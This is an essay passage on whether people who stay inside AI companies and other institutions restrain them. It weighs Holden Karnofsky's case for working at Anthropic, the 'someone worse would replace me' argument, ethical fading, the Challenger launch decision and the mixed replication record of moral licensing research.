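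The studies differ in too many ways to say exactly when a norm holds, but it seems unwise to rely on one when a replacement is certain and visible. People worried about AI don't have a clear norm anyway, since some think working at an AI company is inherently unethical and others urge their friends to apply. None of these experiments tested the insider's stronger claim that someone worse would take their place, because the other people in them were no worse than the participants.

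### Karnofsky's case for working at an AI company

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023), David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers, who often thought that the questions in responsible AI guidelines lay outside their power or responsibility. They were building parts that other people would assemble into products. Their view resembles the spreading of responsibility that Bandura described, but it was not always an excuse. For *It's About Power* (2023), Widder and three other colleagues surveyed 115 software workers and interviewed 21, and found that insecure jobs and employers' incentives often kept people from acting on their concerns. Neither study was designed to measure how many engineers believe that someone worse would take their place.

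Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025, has given one of the fullest defences of working at an AI company. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded that July, he agreed with his critics that you should hold back from something, such as littering, when the world would be better off if everyone who thinks like you held back. But he denied that this applies to AI development, because many of the people building AI don't believe in the dangers, or may not care about them, and would go on racing whatever he did. He argued that if Anthropic dropped out, its rivals would be delighted and would find it easier to recruit.

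He then imagined that everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies. He thought development would slow a little because it would lose some talented people. He would welcome the slowdown but thought the overall result would be bad, because only a leading company can reduce the danger in certain ways. Such a company can develop safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy, attract staff by being responsible so that rivals have to compete on responsibility too, and tell the world how the most powerful models behave.

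Karnofsky concedes that worried people who work at these companies speed up AI development, but he believes the good they do there outweighs this. His argument therefore applies better to safety researchers, who do some of the work that is supposed to justify the company's existence, than to engineers who make the models more powerful and so add to the speed he regrets. Such an engineer would have to show that her work keeps the company near the front, that its position there makes the safety work effective, and that this is worth the extra speed.

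How far cheap safety measures spread from one company to another is an empirical question. Karnofsky's main example came from farming. Campaigners funded by Open Philanthropy asked grocers and fast-food companies to pledge to use only cage-free eggs, and the companies agreed surprisingly quickly. He estimates that they have kept perhaps half of those pledges, or more. This is decent evidence that firms will adopt an improvement if it costs them little. But the campaigners won the pledges by protesting outside the companies, and did not need to run battery farms themselves.

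Karnofsky's picture of the rivals is also uncertain. If leaders at several companies fear less responsible competitors, as his colleague Samuel Marks described, then at least some of the race involves people who would slow down if they could trust others to do the same, which Karnofsky said was not the problem. Both men could be partly right, since some people in the race may be afraid and others simply eager.

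Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president, one of its founders, and has a large financial stake in the company's success. He argued that these ties meant he gave up less by joining than most people would, because much of what a non-profit can offer is neutrality, and nobody would regard him as neutral anywhere. That is a sensible reason for him, but someone without his ties should not simply borrow his conclusion.

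### Did Anthropic's founders speed up the race they feared?

Critics of Anthropic say that its founders helped create the competitors who now justify its existence. Before they founded the company in 2021, several of them worked at OpenAI, where Dario Amodei helped lead the development of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to the journalist Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), Amodei argued that OpenAI should make its language model larger as fast as possible but delay its release, so that it would get far enough ahead to have time for safety. Microsoft was about to supply a computer with ten thousand of the most powerful chips then available, and Amodei wanted to use all of them at once for GPT-3. Some colleagues preferred to go more gradually.

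In 2020 Amodei and his colleagues published their findings on how language models improve with size, and OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3. Researchers at Google and Meta asked their managers for the resources to build similar models. The managers mostly declined until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and other companies rushed to build their own. Hao concluded that before then, no other company or group of investors had been ready to spend without limit on larger models. If she is right, someone else would have taken some years longer to do the same than people at OpenAI believed, and the extra time might have been useful.

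But OpenAI might have built larger models without Amodei, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its leading scientist, Ilya Sutskever, also wanted to. Google had invented the design on which GPT-3 was based. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for research, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic's restraint delayed the public race by a few months at most, roughly as Karnofsky's argument would predict.

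But OpenAI could release ChatGPT partly because of what Anthropic's founders had built while they worked at OpenAI. By 2022 the founders were probably right that others would go ahead without them, but their own work had helped make that true. People who join a race because they think it is inevitable make it slightly more likely, and can later cite it as proof that they were right.

The reasons have also changed over time. At OpenAI the aim was to gain a lead and use it for safety. Anthropic said at first that it needed large models so it could study them, and in 2023 it wrote that it must make every effort to keep such research from speeding up dangerous technology. Two years later Karnofsky said the company should care a lot about winning. Circumstances had changed a great deal by then, and each reason may have been sound when people gave it. But all of them supported building more powerful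 models, and keeping the same conclusion while the reasons for it change is one warning sign of a self-serving belief.

### Testing the argument

An insider who relies on the replacement argument should be able to say who would replace her, not just that it would be "someone worse." She may know who came second when she got the job, or which colleague would take over her work. It's also possible that nobody would replace her. Karnofsky's own thought experiment assumes that when worried people leave AI companies, others do not fully make up for the lost talent. If ten specialists turn down a harmful project and the institution can find only seven others, each refusal leaves the project with an average of 0.3 fewer specialists. The loss may be much larger for a rare skill.

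She should also be able to say how much worse the successor would be, and in which decisions. She needs to imagine a real candidate reading the same test results and dealing with the same lawyers, rather than an unscrupulous person in general. If she can't name one decision in the past two years that the candidate would probably have got wrong, the difference between them is likely to be small. Whatever its size, she has to weigh it against the harm in the work she does herself, which would otherwise be on her successor's conscience, as in the case of George and his keener colleague.

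For someone starting or joining a competitor, the comparison has to include what the newcomer does to everyone else. Suppose that a founder believes there is a 30 per cent chance of disaster if the present leader builds a dangerous technology, and a 20 per cent chance if his own more careful company does. He has a 40 per cent chance of overtaking the leader. The overall risk if he starts the company is

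0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 30% = 26%

which is better than 30. But if another competitor makes everyone hurry, and this adds 5 points to the risk whoever wins, the sum becomes

0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 35% = 31%

and he has made things slightly worse, even though he was right that his company would be the more careful one. Anything above 4 points of added risk would have cancelled the benefit. Founders usually have a fairly detailed picture of their rival's carelessness and a much vaguer one of how fast the rival will move once they exist.

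The last test is whether everyone in the race can give the same reason. If five companies each continue because they believe they are the most careful of the five, at least four of them are wrong. An insider can't tell from the strength of her own conviction whether her company is the one that is right, since people at the other four may feel just as sure. Karnofsky's answer is that the others are not giving this reason, because many of them see no danger to be careful about. He compared the situation to meeting tigers in the wilderness, where someone who fights back has not betrayed an agreement. The comparison holds for rivals who would race in any case, but not for those who are racing because they see him as the same kind of threat.

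People who sincerely continue only because others would should welcome a rule that stopped everyone, including themselves. Karnofsky says that he would like the world to move more slowly and that the risk can't become low without government policy. Anthropic's record is harder to interpret. In 2024 it asked California's legislators to drop parts of a safety bill that would have let the state act before any harm occurred, and after they amended the bill, Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. People who feel replaceable may not support a rule that binds everyone, however. In experiments for his dissertation, Holzmann (2026) let other consumers buy whatever a participant had declined, then asked participants to vote on a carbon price that would bind them all. Their support was no higher than that of participants whose restraint had made a difference, and it was five points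 lower when the revenue would go into the general state budget.

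## How do an insider's personal limits move?

Insiders who defend staying often add that they have a red line, an act or event they would not accept, such as the bombing of a city or the sale of a product that failed its safety tests. A red line lets an insider do what good she can and leave before the worst happens, but only if she recognises the event when it comes and minds it as much as she expected to. Psychologists and sociologists have described several ways a line can move without anyone deciding to move it, though some of their best-known evidence has not held up.

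### How a moral question drops out of view

Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004) described "ethical fading", in which people lose sight of the moral side of a decision and so can do wrong without noticing that they have made a moral decision. A person in this position still cares about right and wrong in general, but while making the decision she is thinking about something else, such as a deadline or a budget.

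Tenbrunsel and Messick blamed this partly on euphemism. An engineer who has written "thermal event" in forty reports about burning heaters may no longer picture a bedroom on fire. They also blamed small steps, because people tend to judge an action against the last one they accepted. Suppose a safety reviewer would once have rejected a heater that failed 6 tests in 100. She passes one that fails 2 in 100, and each new model is half a percentage point worse than the last. Eight models later she is passing heaters that fail 6 in 100, though she has never accepted an increase of more than half a point. The other causes they named were misjudging what caused a harm and struggling to see one's own conduct as a stranger would. The reviewer may blame each fire on the customer who left the heater on, and have little idea how her files would look to a fire investigator.

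People can also lose sight of a moral question when someone gives them a different one to answer. In an op-ed reposted by Almendron, the business school professors Max Bazerman and Ann Tenbrunsel describe an experiment in which participants who faced a modest fine for breaking an agreement cheated more than those who faced no penalty. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel think the fine made people treat an ethical choice as a financial one. An institution can do much the same by sending an insider's objection to the legal department. The lawyers will say whether the company would be liable, and after a few rounds of comments the insider may be arguing about liability herself. James Thomson was in a similar position when he cleared the map of Laos as routine paperwork.

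Failing to see a moral question is different from seeing it and excusing oneself. Someone who uses moral disengagement has noticed, at least briefly, that there is something to excuse. If a friend asks the reviewer about the fires and she is surprised that anyone would connect them with her work, the question had faded. If she answers at once that the rival's heaters are worse, she had noticed the question and excused herself. A reminder might change her mind in the first case, but in the second she already has an answer to it.

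Ethical fading can happen without self-deception, although Tenbrunsel and Messick treated it as the result of self-deception. Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman (2019), in *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations*, stress that people can behave unethically without intending to. On Mele's account, self-deception also requires a wish that biases how they treat the evidence. A reviewer who misses the moral side of a decision because she is rushing to make many others is just inattentive. She is more likely to be deceiving herself if she misses it only when noticing it would have unwelcome consequences for her.

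### Experiments on small steps

In the best-known experiment on slowly declining standards, Gino and Bazerman (2009, *When misconduct goes unnoticed*) had 76 people act as auditors. In each round, an auditor saw a photograph of a jar holding about $10 in pennies and an estimate of the amount. To approve the estimate, the auditor had to sign a statement that it was within 10 per cent of the truth. For half the auditors, the estimates stayed accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the other half, they rose by about 40 cents a round to the same figure. In the last six rounds, everyone judged identical estimates. Auditors who had seen the slow rise approved 52 per cent of them, and those who had seen the sudden jump approved 24 per cent.

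Both groups had the same weak incentives. Approving a $14 estimate earned 56 cents but carried a one-in-ten chance of a $5 penalty, so an auditor who knew it was false could expect to gain about 6 cents at most. In a second experiment, people approved estimates for twelve rounds and then made their own, which earned them money only if they were nearly right. Those who had seen the slow rise guessed $11.14 on average, and the others $10.23. The slow rise therefore seemed to change what people believed as well as what they would sign, and such a change in belief isn't obviously a moral failing. A person who sees plausible estimates rise gradually may conclude that she is bad at judging jars, while a sudden jump of $4 gives her a reason to distrust whoever supplies them.

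All of these numbers are doubtful. Harvard concluded in 2023 that Francesca Gino had committed research misconduct in other papers, and revoked her tenure in 2025. She maintains her innocence, according to an excerpt from Bazerman's book about the affair, *Inside an Academic Scandal*. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators recorded where their data came from, Bazerman, her only coauthor on the 2009 paper, reported that she was involved in collecting the data for all four of its experiments and that he had never had the raw data. In February 2025 he added that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative experiment from the paper, which did not confirm the original result, and that he no longer stands by the paper's claims. This doesn't show that anyone falsified the data, but it makes the effect a poor basis for advice to insiders.

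In *The Slippery Slope* (2015), Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues studied people's own cheating rather than their tolerance of other people's. Big Think quotes their summary of one experiment, in which people solved problems for money. Of those who could cheat from the start, half cheated for 25 cents a problem in the first round and 60 per cent for $2.50 a problem in the last. Of those who had no chance to cheat until the last round, about 30 per cent cheated for the same $2.50. People who had cheated earlier had also had time to learn how to do it and to see that nobody stopped them, so practice may explain part of the gap.

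In another experiment by Welsh and colleagues, 92 people repeatedly judged which side of a box contained more dots, and some false answers paid better than true ones. Chances to cheat either increased gradually over 50 rounds or appeared suddenly in the last five. Reeck and Ariely (2025) reanalysed the data in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions* and found that, by the end, 12 people in the gradual group were giving the profitable answer every time, compared with 3 in the other group. Shortly before the end, Welsh and colleagues had asked everyone how far they agreed with excuses, for instance that choosing the wrong side was fine as long as one had tried. People in the gradual group agreed more, and this partly accounted for their cheating. They seem to have been excusing themselves, which would mean they had not completely lost sight of the moral question.

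Reeck and Ariely found the same in an experiment with 79 people. Participants who became continuous cheaters rated their conduct as less ethical than the others rated theirs, and they were no more lenient about such cheating in general. But they gave these ratings after the task, and the questionnaire itself may have made them think about ethics again. The experiment also suggests that some of them had lost track of what they were doing. When the screen showed a running count of their left and right answers, 10 per cent became continuous cheaters, compared with 45 per cent when it showed their earnings.

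In 2016 Neil Garrett and colleagues studied how the brain responds to repeated lying. Participants advised a partner on how much money was in a jar of pennies, and in some rounds they could earn more at the partner's expense by exaggerating. Over 60 rounds, the exaggerations grew when they benefited the participant, but not when they cost the participant money and helped only the partner. Of the 55 participants, 25 did the task in a brain scanner. Their amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded less and less to a lie of a given size, and the more the response dropped, the more the next lie tended to grow. Garrett and colleagues reasonably took this to mean that people get used to lying and feel less discomfort about it. But the amygdala responds to many things besides guilt, and 25 people is a small group.

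Later evidence on repetition is mixed. In *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, Reis, Pfister and Foerster (2022) had people roll a die in private and told them that their bonus would depend on the numbers they reported. Honest reports would average 3.5. In the first experiment, the average was 3.82 in the first half of the 90 rolls and 3.70 in the second half. There was no reliable increase in a second experiment either, even when only one randomly chosen roll counted towards the bonus, as in Garrett's study. The participants also had to memorise strings of letters, so this was not a direct repeat of that study. Another reason for unease is that Dan Ariely, who co-authored both Garrett's study and the 2025 paper, has himself faced recent allegations about his research, according to Ethics Unwrapped. He denies wrongdoing, and he and Reeck have made the data from their own three experiments available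 for others to check.

Köbis and colleagues (2017), in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, found that people were more likely to commit severe bribery when the chance came abruptly than when they could work up to it, the opposite of a slippery slope. In one of their experiments, 86 students played the head of a construction company bidding for a public contract. Some could first invite an official to a banquet and later offer him a private holiday, while others could offer the holiday straight away. According to Pacific Standard's *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First*, the odds of severe bribery were 4.82 times higher when the chance came abruptly. If a fifth of people would offer the holiday after the banquet, for example, more than half would offer it straight away. The pattern held across four studies.

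Small steps may increase cheating in some settings, but a single large temptation can be worse. Bernard Madoff told Vanity Fair that his kind of fraud starts with taking "a little bit", and UNC Kenan-Flagler uses the remark to illustrate the slippery slope. But Madoff had good reason to say that he had slipped into fraud gradually. An insider who watches only for slow decline may be unprepared when her boss asks her to do something terrible, says it is only this once, and gives a persuasive reason.

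### The shuttle's damaged seals

An organisation's standards can slip even if nobody's personal standards do. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed these joints, and the original design did not allow for any damage to them from hot gas.

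After the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eaten into one of the O-rings. They tested how much damage a ring could take and concluded that this one would have held with much more. They therefore accepted some erosion as a risk, and when later flights came back with worse damage, they compared it with damage they had already accepted. Vaughan found the same sequence repeatedly: a sign of danger, official acknowledgement, a review of the evidence, an official decision to accept the risk, and another launch. In 1985, gas burned through the main ring in one joint and damaged the backup. NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for each flight.

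The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching in the forecast cold. They worried that cold rubber might not seal the booster joints in time. NASA managers challenged their data. While the company conferred in private, a senior Thiokol manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then reversed its advice.

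In Vaughan's account, the managers followed NASA's rules and did not knowingly gamble with the astronauts' lives. She argued that after years of accepting damage, they saw this launch as one more judgement within those rules. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, was harsher. He compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

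Not everyone involved had grown used to the damage. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had warned in writing six months earlier that a failure could kill people, and he argued against the launch that night. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch, so a manager in Utah signed it. Boisjoly's and McDonald's own limits had not moved, but engineers who were used to having to prove that a launch was safe now had to prove that this one was unsafe. An engineer who joined the programme in 1985 would have found eroded rings described in the files as an acceptable risk, and could have gone along with the next launch without lowering any standard of her own.

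### "I would leave if they did that"

An insider who knows all this may still be confident she would refuse when it mattered. In *To Defy or Not to Defy* (2012), Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange compared such predictions with what people did. An experimenter in Amsterdam told students about a planned study of sensory deprivation and said an earlier trial had caused panic and hallucinations. He asked each student to write a message persuading friends to take part, using words such as "exciting" and "superb" and leaving out the bad effects. He then left the room. The students could refuse, and could also report the study to a research ethics committee by putting a form in a mailbox.

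The researchers fully described this situation to 138 other students and asked what they would do and what a typical student at their university would do. The table compares their predictions with the behaviour of the 149 students who faced the request.

| | Predicted for themselves | Predicted for a typical student | What students did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the message and report nothing | 3.6% | 18.8% | 76.5% |
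| Refuse but report nothing | 31.9% | 43.9% | 14.1% |
| Report the study to the committee | 64.5% | 37.3% | 9.4% |

More than 96 per cent of the students asked to predict their own behaviour said they would refuse or report the study, but fewer than 24 per cent of those who faced the request did either. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at most about one in four of the people who expected to resist would have done so. Their predictions about other students were less optimistic and more accurate, but still far off. Personality tests did not reliably distinguish the students who resisted from those who complied, so an insider's belief that she is principled may not tell her much about whether she would resist.

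According to Ethical Systems' *Ethical Fading* (2020), such gaps arise because people predict that they will do what they think they should, but when the moment comes, the ethical considerations may have faded and they do what they want. This fits the Amsterdam experiment fairly well. The students who made predictions read the whole story and could hardly miss that it was about right and wrong, while those who faced the request had a polite experimenter in front of them and a message to write. But the experiment can't show that the moral question had faded for them. Many may have known that they should refuse but found it too awkward.

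The students also had only a few minutes and nobody to consult, while an insider may have months to think about her red line and friends who will ask her about it. But the students could have walked out and lost almost nothing, and she may lose her salary. It isn't clear which difference matters more, and the exact percentages shouldn't be applied to people deciding whether to resign. But insiders resemble the students in that nearly all of them make the prediction, including most of those who will not live up to it. An employer, a friend or the insider herself therefore learns very little from hearing her make it.

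She may not learn much from her own failures either. Tenbrunsel told Notre Dame News that people who wrongly expect to behave ethically later believe that they did. An insider who meant to resign over a decision but only sent a mildly worded email may believe a year later that she stood up to the board.

### Drift or a good reason?

People also move their limits for good reasons. A newcomer may promise herself that she will leave if the company releases a product over a reviewer's objection, then discover that one reviewer objects to everything. A weaker emotional reaction also doesn't always mean worse judgment. A medical student who faints at her first operation and calmly assists at her fiftieth hasn't become a worse person, although brain scans might show her response shrinking over time, as they did for Garrett's participants.

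What separates learning from drift is whether the person has found out something that ought to have changed her mind, and by how much. "We did it before and nothing happened" is evidence, but it is usually weaker than it feels. Before Challenger's last launch, shuttles had flown 24 times without losing a crew. Suppose that one flight in 25 was likely to end in disaster. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been

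(24/25)²⁴ ≈ 0.375

If the shuttle was almost perfectly safe, the chance of 24 safe flights would have been close to 1. Someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should, after those flights, still have given the dangerous one a probability of 0.375/(0.375 + 1), or about 27 per cent. This calculation leaves out the damaged rings, which were evidence of danger.

The new evidence also has to bear on the reason for the limit. Suppose an insider has said she would leave if her company stopped using outside testers, because she thinks its own testers are under pressure to pass everything. The company drops the outside testers but gives its own testers the power to block a release, and they use it twice against the wishes of the sales department. This gives her a reason to stay that addresses her original worry, which a year without accidents would not do on its own.

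To notice that her limit has moved, an insider has to compare it with the one she started with, not with last year's. She can't rely on memory, for the reason Tenbrunsel gave, so some insiders put their limits in writing. Someone who, like Holden Karnofsky, doesn't draw a line in advance avoids setting a limit that later turns out to be foolish, but she also gives up the easiest way to find out that she has moved. She would have to ask people what she told them when she took the job.

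## Do past good deeds make later compromises easier?

An insider may give way on something important soon after winning an argument. Suppose a safety reviewer persuades her company to fit a cut-off switch to its living-room heater. A month later she approves a nursery heater without one, and it bothers her less than she would have expected. Psychologists call this moral licensing, which means feeling freer to act badly after acting well. If it is common, it is a particular problem for insiders, because the victories that justify their staying would also make their next compromise easier. But attempts to repeat the experiments that supported the idea have mostly failed, and some have found that a good deed makes another more likely.

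### The applicant anyone would have hired

Monin and Miller (2001), in *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice*, asked 132 Princeton students to choose one of five applicants for a job at a consulting firm. One applicant had the best grades and a degree from a prestigious college. This applicant was a white woman for some students, a black man for others, and a white man for the rest. The other four applicants were always white men.

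The students then read about a second job, either selling cement on building sites, where the bargaining could be harsh, or joining a small-town police force whose officers told racist jokes. They rated whether the job suited a man better than a woman, or a white person better than a black person, on a seven-point scale where 4 was neutral. Students who had been able to choose a woman or a black man for the first job averaged 4.8, and the others averaged 4.4.

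Choosing the star candidate proved very little about anyone's attitudes, since turning down someone so strong would have been foolish. Monin and Miller compared the students to organisations that publicly point to their few minority employees as proof of fairness. An insider could make the same mistake with a concession that required no sacrifice from the company, such as a switch its lawyers already wanted.

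Monin and Miller thought a good deed serves as a credential. It shows what sort of person you are, so whatever you do next looks more innocent. Other psychologists have compared good deeds to credit in a bank account, which people can draw on when they do something bad. In *Licensing via Credentials*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) explain that a credential changes how people interpret the later act, while credit leaves it looking as bad as before. With a credential, the reviewer might think, "I'm the one who fought for the switch, so I wouldn't be approving this heater if it were dangerous," whereas with credit she might think, "It's a bad heater, but I've done my share this year."

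Only a moral credential has to involve self-deception, since a reviewer relying on moral credit can admit that the heater is dangerous. In theory, a credential works best when the later act is open to interpretation and concerns the same kind of issue as the earlier good deed. Credit should depend less on these conditions, so a reviewer might even draw on a weekend of volunteering.

### How well the effect has held up

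Irene Blanken and colleagues pooled 91 studies with 7,397 participants in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (2015). They estimated that doing a good deed worsened later behaviour by 0.31 standard deviations, so a typical person who had done one went on to behave worse than about 62 per cent of the people who had not. Published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that researchers had left some disappointing results unpublished. Kuper and Bott tried to correct for this in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* (2019). One method reduced the estimate to 0.18, and another to −0.05, which is effectively zero. They suspected that the true effect lay between the two.

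Direct replications have not supported the effect either. Blanken and three colleagues tried three times to repeat an experiment in which people who wrote about their own good qualities then gave less to charity. They did not find the effect, even with 940 participants (*Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, 2014). Xiao and colleagues repeated Monin and Miller's hiring experiment online with 932 Americans. Choosing a black applicant made almost no difference to what people said about the police job. People who had chosen a woman were *less* inclined to favour a man for the cement job than those who had not had the chance to choose one.

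Monin and Miller's first experiment has held up a little better. Men who had the chance to reject crudely sexist statements, such as "Most women are not really smart", were then more willing to say that the cement job suited a man. Xiao and colleagues report that a large multi-site project replicated the effect, but at 0.14 standard deviations rather than the original 0.87.

Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, drew studies at random from the literature, to guard against picking the weakest ones, and repeated them with two and a half times as many people. About 73 per cent of the original findings had shown licensing. Of the 25 findings in the replications, two showed it, one only marginally, while five showed the opposite and 18 showed no clear effect. If the true effects are as small as those in the replications, the typical original study had about an 11 per cent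 chance of detecting one.

### Does it matter who is watching?

Donnelly and colleagues ran all their replications online, where participants usually answer alone. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, argue that this is why so many replications fail. They think people allow themselves to behave worse after a good deed mainly because they have shown *others* that they are good. Someone with an established reputation can behave slightly worse without losing it, but a participant who answers alone has not built one.

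A meta-analysis sorted 115 experiments by whether anyone could see what the participants did. The effect of an earlier good deed was 0.65 standard deviations when people knew that someone was watching and 0.13 when nobody was. After a correction for publication bias, the figures were 0.51 and −0.01. But the estimate for people who were watched comes from only 11 results and 546 people, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 0.8. The experiments also differed in many ways besides the audience. Monin and Miller had found that students favoured a white police officer just as much when the experimenter who collected that answer knew nothing about their earlier choice. This was evidence that the students were reassuring themselves, but there were only 30 of them.

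If Rotella and colleagues are right, insiders work in conditions that favour licensing, since the same managers and coworkers see both the victory and the compromise. But licensing would then be weaker evidence of self-deception, because the reviewer might know quite well that the nursery heater is dangerous, and also that nobody will call her careless after the fuss she made about the switch.

Their theory also fits small lapses better than large ones. They don't expect anyone to steal a car after giving to charity, and they think the later act should reveal no more about a person's character than the earlier one did. An insider who accepts a compromise much larger than her concession is outside that range, so the best evidence for licensing gives little reason to attribute her decision to it.

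### When one good deed leads to another

Salespeople and charities have long relied on the opposite effect. In an experiment that Monin and Miller describe, people who had answered a short survey about household products were more willing to let five men inspect their home for two hours. Agreeing to the small request may have made them see themselves as helpful, and refusing the larger one would have conflicted with that view.

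Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, pooled 217 results from both kinds of research. Good deeds reliably led to more good deeds only when researchers asked people for a small favour to a good cause and then a bigger one (an effect of 0.44 standard deviations). They reliably led to worse behaviour only in studies that gave people a chance to do something bad, such as cheat (0.25 standard deviations). So an insider who has won the switch may be more willing to campaign for a fire-resistant casing, and also slightly more willing to approve a heater she shouldn't.

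Psychologists have proposed several explanations of when each effect occurs. Good deeds that require sacrifice may lead to more good deeds, while easy ones may make people feel free to behave worse. If so, a reviewer who risked her job over the switch would be less likely to relax afterwards than one whose boss agreed at once. People may also relax when they think of a good deed as progress towards a goal, but keep going when they see it as a sign of commitment to that goal. Monin and Miller expected licensing to disappear when the later act was plainly wrong, because that act would make the earlier good deed look insincere.

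None of these ideas is well established. Rotella and colleagues found that the ambiguity of the later act made no difference, and Ferguson and colleagues concluded that existing theories can't readily explain their results. For now, the best guide to whether a past good deed will make a later compromise easier is what the person has a chance to do next, and perhaps who will see it.

### A concession won in advance

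People may also do a good deed because they expect to do something dubious afterwards. In the experiments reported in *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials* (Merritt, Effron and colleagues, 2012), participants who expected to do something that could look racist, such as turning down a black applicant, first tried to show that they were not racist. Similarly, a reviewer who already senses that she will approve the nursery heater might fight for the switch partly to feel better about approving the heater.

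An insider might also excuse a compromise by counting good deeds she hasn't done yet. National Affairs' *The Dark Side* reprints a summary of experiments in which people who expected to do a good deed in the future showed more racial bias in the meantime. The objection that an official in James Thomson's effectiveness trap is saving for later could likewise excuse a compromise now. According to the review *When virtue leads to villainy*, people who need a moral licence also exaggerate how bad the actions they rejected would have been. An insider might exaggerate the harm of a plan she helped to stop, which would make her own compromise look mild by comparison.

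She could even regard the compromise itself as a good deed, since it helped her employer. *Emotional and Subsequent Behavioral Responses After Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior* reviews research on employees who do wrong for their organisation's benefit. These employees often feel proud or entitled, and those who do are more likely to misbehave again. Most of this evidence is correlational, so it may only show that some employees are more inclined than others both to break rules and to feel entitled. The experiments on strategic and future good deeds belong to the same literature as the studies that have failed to replicate, so they suggest possibilities to check but are weak grounds for accusing anyone.

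### Bargain or licence?

The reviewer could also have made a sensible deal. People with little power seldom get everything they want, and she may have had to give up the nursery heater to save the living-room one. Either way, an outsider sees a concession followed by a compromise.

Suppose the switch prevents 10 fires a year and the nursery heater will cause 30. If she approves the nursery heater and keeps the switch, the company's products cause 20 more fires a year than they would with neither. The table compares this with what she can expect if she refuses.

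| What would happen if she refused | Extra fires if she approves | Expected extra fires if she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Company drops the switch; 20% chance of stopping the nursery heater | 20 | 24 |
| Company drops the switch; 50% chance of stopping the nursery heater | 20 | 15 |
| Company keeps the switch; 20% chance of stopping the nursery heater | 20 | 14 |

If the company would drop the switch were she to refuse, approving is better as long as her chance of stopping the nursery heater is below one in three. If the company will keep the switch whatever she does, any chance of stopping the nursery heater is a reason to refuse. The 10 fires she has already prevented are an achievement, but her decision can't change them. A person who still counts them in favour of approving is using a past success as a licence to compromise.

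So it matters whether her boss knows there is a deal. In a bargain, both sides can say what each gave and what happens if one of them backs out. If the reviewer thinks of the switch as her condition for approving the nursery heater but her boss has never heard of this, the deal exists only in her mind. Her later behavior also helps show whether she made a deal. If the company quietly leaves the switch out of next year's model, a reviewer who made a deal will notice and withdraw her approval, while one who only wanted to feel better about approving has no reason to check.

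Some bargains are looser than this. She may approve the heater to earn goodwill, expecting her boss to listen next time. That can be reasonable, but she should be able to say what she will ask for and roughly when, and she should expect more in return for a large compromise than for a small one. If any recent victory, however small or unrelated, would have made her feel better about approving the heater, she probably wasn't bargaining.

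She may have done neither. Perhaps she was tired, or had lost the argument, or her standards had slipped gradually for reasons unrelated to the switch. A single case of a concession followed by a compromise is poor evidence of licensing, especially when the average effect may be close to zero.

### Credit for what colleagues do

People may also feel licensed by good deeds they had no part in. Kouchaki's *Vicarious Moral Licensing* (2011) reports five studies in which people were more willing to express prejudiced attitudes when members of their group had already shown themselves unprejudiced. Rotella and colleagues left such studies out of their analysis, so their findings about being watched may not apply to them.

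A company's safety or ethics team may reassure other employees too much. An engineer who walks past the team's office every morning may feel that she belongs to a responsible company, and worry less about her own part of the product. The men who escalated the Vietnam War seem to have been reassured in a similar way by hearing George Ball's objections. People may also judge a respected critic's own decisions more leniently. *Will You Forgive Your Supervisor’s Wrongdoings?* reports that employees were more tolerant of abuse by supervisors who had behaved ethically before, and tended to blame the victims or the organisation instead. Colleagues who remember the reviewer's fight for the switch might likewise assume that a heater she has approved is safe.

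The idea that a safety team eases everyone else's conscience is only a hypothesis. Kouchaki studied prejudice, and no participant in those experiments had to decide whether to report a fault. A visible safety team might instead make new engineers more careful by showing them that the company takes faults seriously.

If the hypothesis is right, even a small effect could matter, because the rest of the company is much larger than the team. Suppose that 100 engineers each catch two dangerous faults a year, and a safety team catches another 15. If the team's presence makes the engineers 5 per cent less watchful, they miss 10 faults they would have caught, and the company still catches 5 more than it would without the team. If they become 10 per cent less watchful, they miss 20, and the company catches 5 fewer. The team has then made the products more dangerous, even though every member can point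 to faults they found.

If a safety team tests every heater for overheating, engineers can sensibly spend less time on overheating and more on something else, so relaxing in this way isn't necessarily moral licensing. It would be more worrying if they also became careless about the wiring, which the team never checks. A company could test for this by planting harmless faults of both kinds, telling a random half of its engineers about the safety team's recent successes, and comparing how many faults of each kind the two halves report.

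## When has staying in government restrained it since Vietnam?

Experiments can suggest how insiders come to overrate their influence, but determining whether a particular insider restrained an institution requires a record of what it was about to do, who objected, and what it did next. Such records are unusually good for two disputes at the US Justice Department, in 2004 and 2021. Investigators collected notes, emails and testimony from many of the people involved, and it is fairly clear what the government would have done if the objectors had given in. The claims of officials who stayed through the Iraq war of 2003 or the everyday business of the first Trump administration are much harder to check.

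### The surveillance programme of 2004

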